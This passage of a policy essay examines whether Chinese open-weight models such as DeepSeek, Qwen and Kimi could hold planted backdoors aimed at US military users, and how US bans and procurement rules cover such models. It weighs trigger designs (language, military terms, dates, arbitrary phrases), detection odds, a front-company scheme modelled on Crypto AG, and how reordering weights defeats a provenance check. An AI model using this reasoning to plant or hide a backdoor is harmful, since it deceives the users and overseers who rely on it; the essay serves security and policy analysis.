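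American officials have made more specific allegations against DeepSeek. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations beyond letting them use its open models. Much of the evidence outsiders can check is purchasing records, which show only that military units wanted DeepSeek's models. That December, committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino joined other Republicans in asking the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). An earlier bipartisan report by the House Select Committee on China (2025) accused DeepSeek of funneling American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party, a risk that local hosting largely removes.

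The most specific public claim of contact between a developer and Chinese military intelligence concerns Zhipu. In an annex to the November report, the committees described several visits to Zhipu's Beijing headquarters, the latest in August 2026, by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force. The bureau's work is understood to include cyber espionage, electronic warfare and signals interception. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what was discussed, IANS reported.

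Those visits would make as much sense if the bureau wanted to buy Zhipu's models as if it wanted to plant something in them, since the PLA had asked for Zhipu's GLM models as early as October 2024. A cyber unit would also have an obvious interest in a company whose newest model is very good at finding ways into computers.

The companies reject the allegations or do not answer them. When the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025 for helping China's military modernize, Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. A White House memo leaked that November accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets, and Alibaba dismissed it as nonsense. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about the State Department's claims. In February 2025, when several governments were restricting DeepSeek's app, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing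 has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. The ministry's statement covers spying through an app, but not whether the state would ask for changes to a model.

In September 2026 three US agencies said that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai) had used distillation to extract capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", the Associated Press (2026) reported. Beijing rejected this accusation too, with foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning calling it a smear and crediting Chinese self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Even if the agencies are right, the Chinese government may have known about the copying without directing it, let alone asking the companies to sabotage their own models.

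### Aiming at users nobody can name

Unlike a saboteur who sells equipment to an army, a developer that publishes a model's weights does not know who will use them. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, it could hardly have known that a Pentagon supplier would later own a product built on it.

The behavior must therefore be triggered by something in what its targets type. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a military target, and the trigger catches 90 percent of targets and 0.1 percent of other users. It would then catch about 111 other users for every target it caught, and any of them might notice and complain. To catch no more other users than targets, the trigger could misfire on only about one other user in 111,000.

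English alone would be far too broad a trigger, and is useful only in combination with narrower cues. It would spare most users in China but affect the foreign customers Beijing is trying to attract. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen as its foundation and that Huawei has integrated DeepSeek for African markets.

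A trigger that depends on the prompt naming the American military as the customer is more precise, because few people in China tell a model that they are writing software for the Pentagon. But it would often miss American soldiers, since few would identify themselves when asking a model to summarize a report. It would work better on a contractor whose standing instructions name the customer, or whose code contains recognizable American conventions. Suspicious American testers have already tried this trigger.

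A planted behavior triggered by place names and military terms could also affect the rival state's own armed forces, which write about the same places. Chinese military researchers have built or proposed AI tools for studying American forces. If such a tool used a model that distorted its answers about American bases and weapons, it would mislead the Chinese analysts who relied on it. The planter could add a condition, such as a request for an answer in English, but each extra condition is another reason the behavior might not activate when its target uses the model.

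A date trigger works without the developer knowing anything about the user, so it would affect everyone whose software gives the model the date, which could include Chinese forces. The May 2026 project that specified DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax for a closed military network would have brought any date-triggered fault in those models into China's own systems. The developer would also have to guess the date of a crisis when training the model, perhaps years ahead.

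Beijing could give its own forces clean copies, but it would then have to make sure that every unit, contractor and hospital used them, since many would otherwise download the public file. More people would have to know that the public file was unsafe. If a clean copy leaked, it would also be awkward to explain why two files with the same name had different checksums.

The planter can avoid much of this difficulty by using an arbitrary phrase as the trigger and releasing it later, for example in documents it expects American analysts to collect. It does not need to know in advance who will use the model, and its own users are safe as long as the phrase stays out of their files. But Microsoft's scanner found fixed phrases more often than any other kind of trigger. The triggers that are hardest to find, such as topics and types of user, are also the most likely to affect the wrong people. A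 planter could still target American military users, but it would have to accept either a greater risk of detection or more accidental victims.

### What Beijing gains from open models

China's leaders have made open models part of their foreign and economic policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and in July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Fedasiuk cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent at the end of 2025.

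*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists what Beijing gains from open-weight models. Developers abroad build on Chinese technology, may come to think better of China, and may buy Chinese cloud services. Chinese startups attract investors and staff. Free models also undercut the prices that American developers charge.

Some American analysts see a plan to create dependence. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, said Beijing was using state policy and capital to kill competition (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams 2026), from CSIS, also presents the contest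 as commercial, and says America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper alternative.

Such a plan works only while foreigners are willing to run the models. Sabotaging them early would risk losing the whole market for a military benefit that might never come. If the plan succeeds, however, foreign users will find it harder to stop using the models, and a government that expected them to stay might worry less about the sabotage being discovered.

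In the same speech, Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster concludes that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance this aim with openness. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thinks China may come to find the most capable models too dangerous to release openly because of what they could do in cyberattacks or biology. Webster is confident that the state could stop a release, but that takes a single instruction and is much simpler than secretly changing what goes into a model.

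### The cost of exposure

Publishing weights gives the evidence to everybody. If researchers invent a better detection method in 2030, they can apply it to every model that China released in 2026, and Beijing can't recall the copies. A rough condition for planting to be worthwhile is

a · w · G > d · C,

where a is the chance that the target is relying on the model when the planter wants to strike, w is the chance that the behavior then works, G is the military gain, d is the chance that somebody exposes the operation and traces it to Beijing, and C is the cost if they do.

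Nobody knows these numbers, but suppose that a is 5 percent, w is 50 percent, and the risk of exposure is 5 percent a year for ten years. Then d is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and the gain has to be 16 times the loss from exposure. The chance of hitting the target also falls over time because users tend to replace a model within a year or two, while the old file remains available for study.

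The timing of a war could affect whether planting a behavior is worth the risk. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, Chinese AI firms would probably have lost their American customers anyway, so exposure would do them much less harm. A behavior meant for the first day of a war would have to stay hidden only until then. But Beijing would run the risk of exposure through every year of peace before that day, without knowing whether the war would come.

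Exposure may also do less damage than it seems, because intent is very hard to prove from a model's weights. A developer accused of planting a behavior could blame its training data and might well be believed. Suspicion alone doesn't seem to have hurt Chinese models much. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Cohere all published alarming results within a year, but the House chairmen were still complaining in November 2026 that American companies were adopting more Chinese models. Montgomery predicts that companies will keep ignoring security to cut costs. Clear proof of sabotage would probably have a much larger effect, but whoever planted the behavior might reasonably hope that nobody would ever get it.

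An intelligence service could gain from planting a behavior in a company's model, but the company would lose business if the operation were exposed. Alibaba sells cloud services around the world and has shares listed in New York, so its managers have every reason to resist. Under the National Intelligence Law, a central leadership body coordinates intelligence work and the Central Military Commission controls its military side. Xi Jinping leads both, so in principle someone would weigh the commercial damage. No public evidence shows how a dispute between the company and the intelligence service would end.

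### Easier ways to do the same damage

Planting a behavior would take a developer very little money or computing. But the developer has no way to know whether the right people have adopted the model or whether the behavior still works in their version. Hacking a chosen network avoids both uncertainties, and China does it on an enormous scale. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lin (2026) recalled the FBI director saying in January 2024 that China's hacking program was bigger than those of all other major nations combined.

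Lin also cites the 2026 threat assessment by American intelligence agencies, who warn that China can gain access to critical infrastructure in advance of a conflict. The agencies expect that if the United States intervened in a conflict over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions to the transportation sector". China could do all of this even if no American downloaded Qwen. When Microsoft and the US government exposed one such campaign, Volt Typhoon, in 2023, Beijing denied responsibility, and no Chinese product lost its customers as a result.

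AI is making ordinary software flaws easier to exploit. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They also describe break-ins that autumn at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker did not need to plant anything in the banks' own models. Defenders can use the same capabilities to find and repair flaws first, so the attackers' advantage may not last.

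The one clear advantage of a planted behavior over hacking is that the victim himself carries it into an isolated network. That would be valuable to China if American forces ran Chinese open-weight models on classified systems, but there is no public evidence that they do. On networks that hackers can already reach, a planted behavior would probably add little to the access they have.

### The Crypto AG precedent

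States have sabotaged exported technology before, and the best-documented case was an American and West German operation. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries during the second half of the twentieth century. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. The agencies had the machines designed so that they could read many customers' messages, while some friendly governments got secure versions. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in February 2020, drawing on internal histories from both agencies.

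The operation is strong evidence that a state will take such a risk and can sustain the effort for decades. It also continued after customers became suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. His story led several customers to suspend or cancel their contracts, but according to the CIA's history, Iran itself resumed buying almost at once.

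Crypto AG had several advantages that Alibaba lacks. Customers trusted it because it appeared to be Swiss, and the Soviet Union and China, which suspected its Western ties, never bought its machines. Alibaba's Qwen models are openly Chinese. Crypto AG also knew its customers and could give each one a different machine, whereas Qwen's users all download the same file. Codebreakers could exploit a weakened cipher without alerting the customer, because they only had to intercept messages the customer was already broadcasting. A planted behavior has to produce an answer or an action, which a suspicious user can record and try to reproduce on another copy.

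An intelligence service could imitate Crypto AG more closely by setting up an apparently American or European company, fine-tuning a popular model for defense work, planting the behavior in that version and offering it to a few chosen buyers. This would solve most of the problem of reaching the intended targets, and exposure would ruin a front company instead of Alibaba. Fewer outsiders would examine a specialized model. No public case of this kind is known, but it fits the incentives better than sabotaging a famous Chinese model such as Qwen.

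### Where the critics of Chinese models differ

Much of the American debate would continue even if everyone agreed that the weights contained no planted behaviors. Moolenaar said in April 2026 that the Chinese models used by Airbnb and Anysphere introduce "hidden vulnerabilities". By July he and Garbarino had acknowledged practical reasons for using such models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks Posed by PRC* (2026). In the November report they compared the models to Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. That comparison is a good argument about dependence, whether or not anyone has planted a behavior in the models.

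Fedasiuk takes deliberate poisoning more seriously than most other opponents of broad bans. He argues in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, that a compromised model could pass leading safety tests. But he also argues that an outright ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable and would also cover thousands of harmless derivatives. He prefers minimum security standards and disclosure, with stricter rules for federal contractors. He aims to deter casual attackers and establish who is accountable when a sophisticated attack succeeds.

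Fedasiuk's evidence that poisoning is already common is less convincing. He cites a security company's count of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but such scans mainly look for ordinary malware and reveal very little about what developers have trained into the weights.

### A Chinese user of an American model

The same premises apply to the PLA researchers who built ChatBIT on Llama. The United States has no law as sweeping as Article 14, and American companies can fight the government in public. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. But American intelligence can also buy a company instead of compelling it, as it did with Crypto AG, and a Chinese security officer would be foolish to rely on American courts for protection.

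An American planter would find it easier to target the Chinese military than a Chinese planter would to target the American military. Chinese soldiers write in Chinese, with military jargon that few American or allied users would type in that language. Taiwan, the ally most likely to be affected by mistake, uses traditional characters, while the mainland uses simplified ones. An American planter would still have to avoid affecting its own intelligence analysts, who feed Chinese military documents to language models for the same reason that the PLA collects American documents.

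ChatBIT's builders had few defenses against a planted behavior. Their fine-tuning was light enough that one might well have survived it, and a comparison of word overlap with another Llama-based model would not have revealed it. They were probably safe mainly because they were not worth attacking. Meta trained the first Llama long before anyone knew of ChatBIT, and proof of sabotage would have damaged the company with users and governments worldwide.

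A PLA command that deployed a current American model would have more reason to worry, and Beijing is already suspicious of some American technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The regulator published no evidence of one, and Chinese buyers had about as much difficulty proving that the chips had none as an American unit would have with Qwen.

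## What government bans cover and what they miss

Most government restrictions on Chinese AI name only DeepSeek, and most of the early ones dealt with its app, which sends what people type to servers in China. American law now bars the armed forces from using any model that DeepSeek developed, even on a network with no outside connection. But the law does not automatically cover Qwen or Kimi, and it is unclear whether it covers models that other companies build from DeepSeek's. None of the American bans clearly covers code that a Chinese model has already written.

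### The first bans

Governments began to restrict DeepSeek within days of R1's release in January 2025. The US Navy told its members not to use the model because of potential security concerns, and the Commerce Department later banned it from government devices, according to Farrell's *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (2026). Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that NASA prohibited staff from using DeepSeek's products with agency data or on agency devices and networks. It also reports that the House of Representatives told its staff not to install DeepSeek on official phones and computers, warning that attackers were already using it to spread malicious software.

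Texas, New York and Virginia soon followed. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* covers "the DeepSeek AI application" and any other application the company developed, on state equipment and state wireless networks. A weights file is not an application in the ordinary sense, so a state employee who downloaded R1 from Hugging Face and ran it with somebody else's software could fairly argue that the order did not apply. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported that lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had proposed broader bans on state devices that would include other Chinese models.

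Other governments were also concerned mainly with data. At the end of January 2025 Taiwan told public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, citing the risk that information would leak across the border. In February Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services. In South Korea several ministries, including defense, blocked access from work computers, and the privacy regulator had new downloads suspended for more than two months while it examined how the company handled personal data. The Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek in July 2025 but exempted the company's open models if users ran them locally with no contact with DeepSeek's servers.

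That exemption makes sense if the governments were worried about data, but not if they were worried about planted behaviors. The early bans are therefore weak evidence of whether these governments believed DeepSeek had hidden anything in its models.

### What Section 1532 bars

Since ChatGPT appeared, Congress has enacted most of its AI legislation through the annual defense bill, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains the main American ban on Chinese models in military use. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text.

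Section 1532 gave the defense secretary 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The term covers any AI, or successor AI, that DeepSeek developed. It also covers AI from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any company that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. The definition applies whether or not the AI comes in an app, was purchased or has a connection to China.

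Contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon. A company that builds radar software for the Air Force and booking software for hotels can therefore still use DeepSeek for the hotel software. This separation can be hard to maintain, because the same engineers may reuse code in both products.

Other Chinese developers fall under a weaker provision. It required the secretary only to consider issuing guidance to exclude AI from any "covered artificial intelligence company" that the secretary judges a national security risk. The term covers AI companies that are domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, are on certain US government lists, or are under uncontrolled influence from one of those countries. If the secretary issues the guidance, contractors must also stop using the excluded models. The secretary could use this provision to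 exclude Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, but the law itself does not ban them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarizes Section 1532 as a ban on systems from DeepSeek, High-Flyer or the four covered nations. A contractor who read only that summary could wrongly conclude that Qwen was already illegal on Pentagon work. In November 2026, the House chairmen were still recommending that the government keep Chinese models out of federal contracts, which suggests that the secretary had not publicly excluded them all.

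Section 1532 refers to several lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. The Pentagon's June 2026 additions to that list made little difference to Section 1532, since any AI company domiciled in China already met the definition. They matter more under a separate law, which has barred the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies since June 30, 2026. A year after that date, it will also bar the Pentagon from buying their goods and services through third parties. Neither rule fits open weights well, because an engineer who downloads a free model signs no contract with its developer, and the rule on indirect purchases exempts components, which could include a model inside a larger product. Section 6703 of the fiscal 2026 act restricts contracts between intelligence agencies and Chinese military companies, according to GovWin IQ's *Which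 AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, but a download is not a contract there either.

The secretary can waive the Section 1532 ban case by case for scientific research, testing and analysis needed for national security, mission-critical functions, and counterterrorism, counterintelligence or "other operational military activities". The exception for testing is sensible because the Pentagon cannot look for planted behaviors in a model it refuses to run. But operational activities could include most of what an armed force does. The secretary must also reduce the risks of a waiver, but decides which steps are necessary, and so largely controls how strict the ban is.

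### Intelligence systems

The rule for intelligence agencies is narrower. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires the director of national intelligence to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems that these agencies or their contractors operate. The standards must include exceptions for research and national security purposes.

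The phrase "application or service" describes DeepSeek's app and its paid access for programmers, but it does not fit a bare weights file well. Congress used the broader phrase "any artificial intelligence" elsewhere in the same act, so a lawyer could argue that it meant something narrower here. The gap is small for agencies such as the National Security Agency, which are part of the Pentagon and must also obey Section 1532. It is wider for the CIA, which is outside the Pentagon and not bound by that section. The director could close the gap by writing standards that mention weights.

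The same act also provides for testing. Section 1533 creates a Pentagon team to set performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 6603 sets testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies host in classified settings, according to GovWin IQ. Such testing comes much closer to addressing planted behaviors than a rule about an app does.

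Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill by October 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the two chambers to agree on a final text.

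Several proposals would add monitoring rather than new bans. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would have the Pentagon's AI office set up a team to monitor adversaries' AI continuously. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would require more reporting from the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). An incident program would be useful whatever a model's origin. One unit might dismiss a single strange refusal, but an office that collected reports from many units could notice that all the refusals involved the same place name.

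### The order to civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the restrictions to civilian agencies with Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and either remove those companies' products immediately or seek an exception. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until October 20. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the secretary's letter June 26.

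DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A council of officials from several agencies reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defense agencies, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and 60 days to challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The government publishes the orders but not the recommendations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). So outsiders cannot judge whatever evidence the council had about DeepSeek.

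The reasons DHS published are mostly about data. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) lists DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal details it collects at sign-up, the prompts users type, and flaws in its iPhone app. DHS also wrote that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This could refer to a planted behavior, but equally to an infected file or poor resistance to misuse. Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns also apply to American models.

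The order extends the removal to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but DHS apparently left "implementations" undefined. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers products that send requests to DeepSeek's servers or run its weights. It could also cover models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. On the widest reading, it would cover any program whose author had asked DeepSeek for help, and an agency would have no practical way to find those programs.

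A standard contract clause requires contractors to check the government's contracting website for such orders and forbids them to provide or use, in performing the contract, anything an applicable order prohibits, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. The clause requires a "reasonable inquiry" into what the company already knows, and expressly does not require an audit. A vendor that bought a renamed DeepSeek derivative from another vendor could therefore comply with the clause and still deliver the model. The clause dates from an interim rule of October 2023, and regulators were still drafting the final version in 2025, according to the National Law Review.

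Agencies with a "compelling justification" could request exceptions within 60 days of the order's issuance. If that period began on July 24, it ended on September 22, four weeks before DHS published the order. An agency that first learned in October that a supplier used DeepSeek might already have missed the deadline.

### Four test cases

Whether these texts cover a particular system can depend on a few words. The table gives the most natural reading in each case, though no court has ruled on any of them. The readings assume that the defense secretary has not excluded other Chinese developers under Section 1532.

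| System | Section 1532: the Pentagon and its contractors | Section 6604: intelligence agencies | DHS order: civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek weights on an isolated military network | Barred without a waiver | Unclear | Does not apply |
| An American company's model distilled from DeepSeek | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| A contractor's coding tool built on Kimi | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
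| Code that a Chinese model wrote before the ban | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

Section 1532 is stricter than the early bans because it makes no exception for local hosting, so it covers DeepSeek weights even on an isolated network. Such a network prevents the data leak that most officials cited, but the ban is still reasonable if planted behaviors are the concern. A military unit loses little by complying because other open models are as good or better.

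Section 1532 treats distilled models very differently depending on who developed them. DeepSeek made R1's distilled versions, so the 70-billion-parameter version is covered AI even though Meta trained the base model. If an American company trains Llama on DeepSeek's answers, the American company is the developer and the model is probably legal. The term "successor artificial intelligence" does not seem to change this, because DeepSeek must also have developed the successor.

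An altered copy of DeepSeek's weights is harder to classify. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to remove Chinese censorship. DeepSeek had done nearly all of the development before that. Section 1532 does not specify how much a company must change a model before it counts as the company's own. A cautious contractor would treat R1 1776 as DeepSeek's, but one that wanted to use it could argue that Perplexity was the developer.

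The uncertainty about derivatives is more serious than the one about distillation. A copy with altered weights can keep a planted trigger, but in experiments, hidden triggers seldom passed to a model trained only on another model's written answers. If officials clarify the DHS order, they should probably start with derivatives.

A ban that names one company can miss similar models from others. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, is Chinese, but none of the three texts covers a contractor who writes Pentagon software with Composer 2, Cursor's coding tool built on Moonshot's Kimi. The defense secretary could already exclude Moonshot's models, but lawyers would then have to decide whether Composer 2 is Moonshot's AI or Cursor's. Cursor would presumably cite its claim that only a quarter of the computing came from the base model. A good rule would avoid this dispute by covering any model that starts from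 excluded weights.

Code that a model wrote before the ban is almost entirely exempt. Section 1532 doesn't require anyone to remove it, because a Python function is not artificial intelligence, even if a model wrote it. The contractor rule covers use of the model, which the contractor may have stopped long ago. The DHS phrase would cover such code only on its broadest reading, and only if the model was DeepSeek's. That reading is unlikely, because few companies keep a record of which lines an assistant wrote.

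This gap matters because flawed code can stay in service for decades after the model that wrote it is obsolete. A broader ban on models would not close it. Security testing of all delivered code would work better, since a reviewer can find a missing login check without knowing whether Qwen, Claude or a human engineer left it out.

### What the House chairmen recommended

The November 2026 report from the two House committees covers much more than DeepSeek. It first recommends building an American alternative and finding out which models are running. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen then call for sharing threat information and strengthening defenses, penalizing illicit extraction from American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley reported that they also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

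A rule for all federal contract work would close the Kimi gap, but it would depend heavily on the recommendation to find out which models are in use. The committees found that much of this use is hard to track. If the ban came before any duty to disclose, it would mostly affect honest companies that know what their products contain. Other companies would keep using renamed models, either without knowing it or without saying so.

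The chairmen's main precedent is telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress eventually provided about $5 billion to "rip and replace" it, the last $3 billion only in December 2024. The chairmen also cite DJI, the Chinese maker whose inexpensive drones spread through police departments, farms and power companies before the government restricted new foreign models in December 2025.

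The comparison fits how Chinese models have spread. They too are cheap and good enough, and most people adopting them aren't thinking about national security. The comparison also supports acting early, because the longer a company waits, the more software it will have built around one model's behavior.

The comparison with telecom equipment fits less well on the technical side. A carrier's equipment needs maintenance and updates from its maker, which gives the maker continuing access. A downloaded model needs neither, and replacing it doesn't require a crew to climb a tower, so the $5 billion is a poor guide to what replacing models would cost. But the chairmen acknowledge that copies of a model are much harder to trace than a radio, which stays where it was installed.

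The Huawei ban is also broader than Section 1532. Under the defense act for fiscal 2019, federal agencies may not contract with a company that uses Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one that has nothing to do with the government. A similar rule for models would force a contractor to choose between federal business and Chinese AI. It would cover the engineer who reuses hotel software in a radar, but also a shipbuilder whose cafeteria has a chatbot based on Qwen. Covering the shipbuilder would do nothing for security and might persuade some commercial suppliers to give up military work.

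### Banning by origin or testing each model

The best argument for banning models by origin is that testing cannot prove a model safe, while refusing it removes whatever risk is in its weights. A procurement officer can also apply a rule about origin without understanding neural networks.

The drawbacks of banning models by origin depend on the alternatives. A classified network can usually use American open-weight models that are a few months behind the Chinese ones, so a ban seems right for classified networks, and also for weapons. It is harder to justify for an unclassified office that wants to translate foreign newspapers, especially if someone checks a sample of the translations against the originals.

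A model's American origin is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Outsiders can poison the data that an American developer collects from the internet, and the developer can train on a Chinese model's answers. An employee of the developer could also tamper with a model for a foreign intelligence service. Officials who treat every domestic model as safe would repeat the mistake of Crypto AG's customers, who trusted the company because it was Swiss. An American developer is much less likely than a Chinese one to sabotage its own model for Beijing, but the Pentagon still needs to test American models and limit what they can do.

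Provenance records would make either approach work better. A supplier would have to state which base model it started from, which other models produced its training data, and who altered the weights. A dishonest supplier could lie, but inspectors with access to the product's weights could check part of the answer. If θ is the product and θ₀ a suspected base model of the same design, they can calculate the relative distance

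r = ‖θ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖.

For two models trained separately, r is typically around 1.4, the square root of two, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Light fine-tuning leaves r close to zero. A supplier could defeat this simple test by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers, so inspectors would need a measure that ignores order. No comparison of weights would reveal distillation, because a distilled model may resemble its teacher only in behavior.

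A good domestic alternative may do more than any of these rules, because contractors who have one will be less tempted to use a Chinese model. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publishing evidence along with the warnings would help.

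### Free speech and private users

A government can generally choose the software on its own computers without raising a serious free-speech problem. Virginia's order goes a little further by barring anyone from using DeepSeek's applications over state wireless networks, which could affect visitors. In December 2023 a federal judge upheld a similar Texas ban on TikTok against a challenge on behalf of professors at public universities, who could still use the app on their own devices and networks.

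A ban on private downloads would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, and critics feared it would make downloading DeepSeek a crime. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing to deliver foreign communist propaganda. A model that repeats Beijing's views is a newer way to receive such propaganda. American appeals courts have also treated software source code as speech, though a judge might decide that model weights, which nobody can read, are more like a machine.

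The government would defend a ban on Chinese open-weight models by citing the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. But the court relied on the danger that China would collect data on Americans. Locally hosted weights send no data to China, so the government would need another justification. Proof that someone had planted a dangerous behavior would be a strong one, much stronger than a general suspicion of Chinese companies.

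*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the US government had imposed no general ban on Chinese open models and was instead combining procurement rules, technical defenses against distillation and support for American competitors. It also had not added more Chinese open-weight developers to the Commerce Department's export blacklist in response to the distillation allegations. Blacklisting would mainly stop Americans from selling technology to those companies, and would not by itself stop Americans from downloading their models.

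### China's rules for American models

China restricts American models mainly by controlling AI services offered to the public. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI require providers to follow official content rules, and services that can influence public opinion must register with the authorities. Apple chose Alibaba as its partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China, although it was working with OpenAI in other countries.

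The same rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exemption would have covered the ChatBIT researchers. Like the early American bans on DeepSeek's app, the rules cover a service that ordinary people use and leave a laboratory free to run downloaded weights.

Chinese rules are more precise than American ones about models derived from other models. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies that build a public service on someone else's base model are to use one that the authorities have registered. This rule applies to the origin of the weights, whatever the final product is called. Its purpose was political control, but American officials could apply the same mechanism to military suppliers by keeping a list of approved base models. A general preference for domestic technology probably affects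 the Chinese military's purchasing more than the rules for public services do.

### The same powers used against Anthropic

American supply chain powers can also be used against companies outside rival states. The director of national intelligence issued the first order under the 2018 act in September 2025, and it excluded Acronis, a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland. An older Pentagon procurement law defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or manipulate a system, while the 2018 act uses the words "any person" and so could cover an American supplier.

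In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised contractors to list every use of Anthropic's technology in their federal contracts, subcontracts and commercial operations, and to plan for doing without it. Most contractors had probably never made such a list for Chinese models. A contractor that checked properly for Anthropic's technology would also have learned which other models its products contained, whatever their origin.

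The exclusion stands after the appeals court's ruling of September 25, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. The judges let the Pentagon act on what a supplier might do. Under that reasoning, DeepSeek would also find it hard to overturn an order in court, and another American developer that fell out with the government would have little protection.

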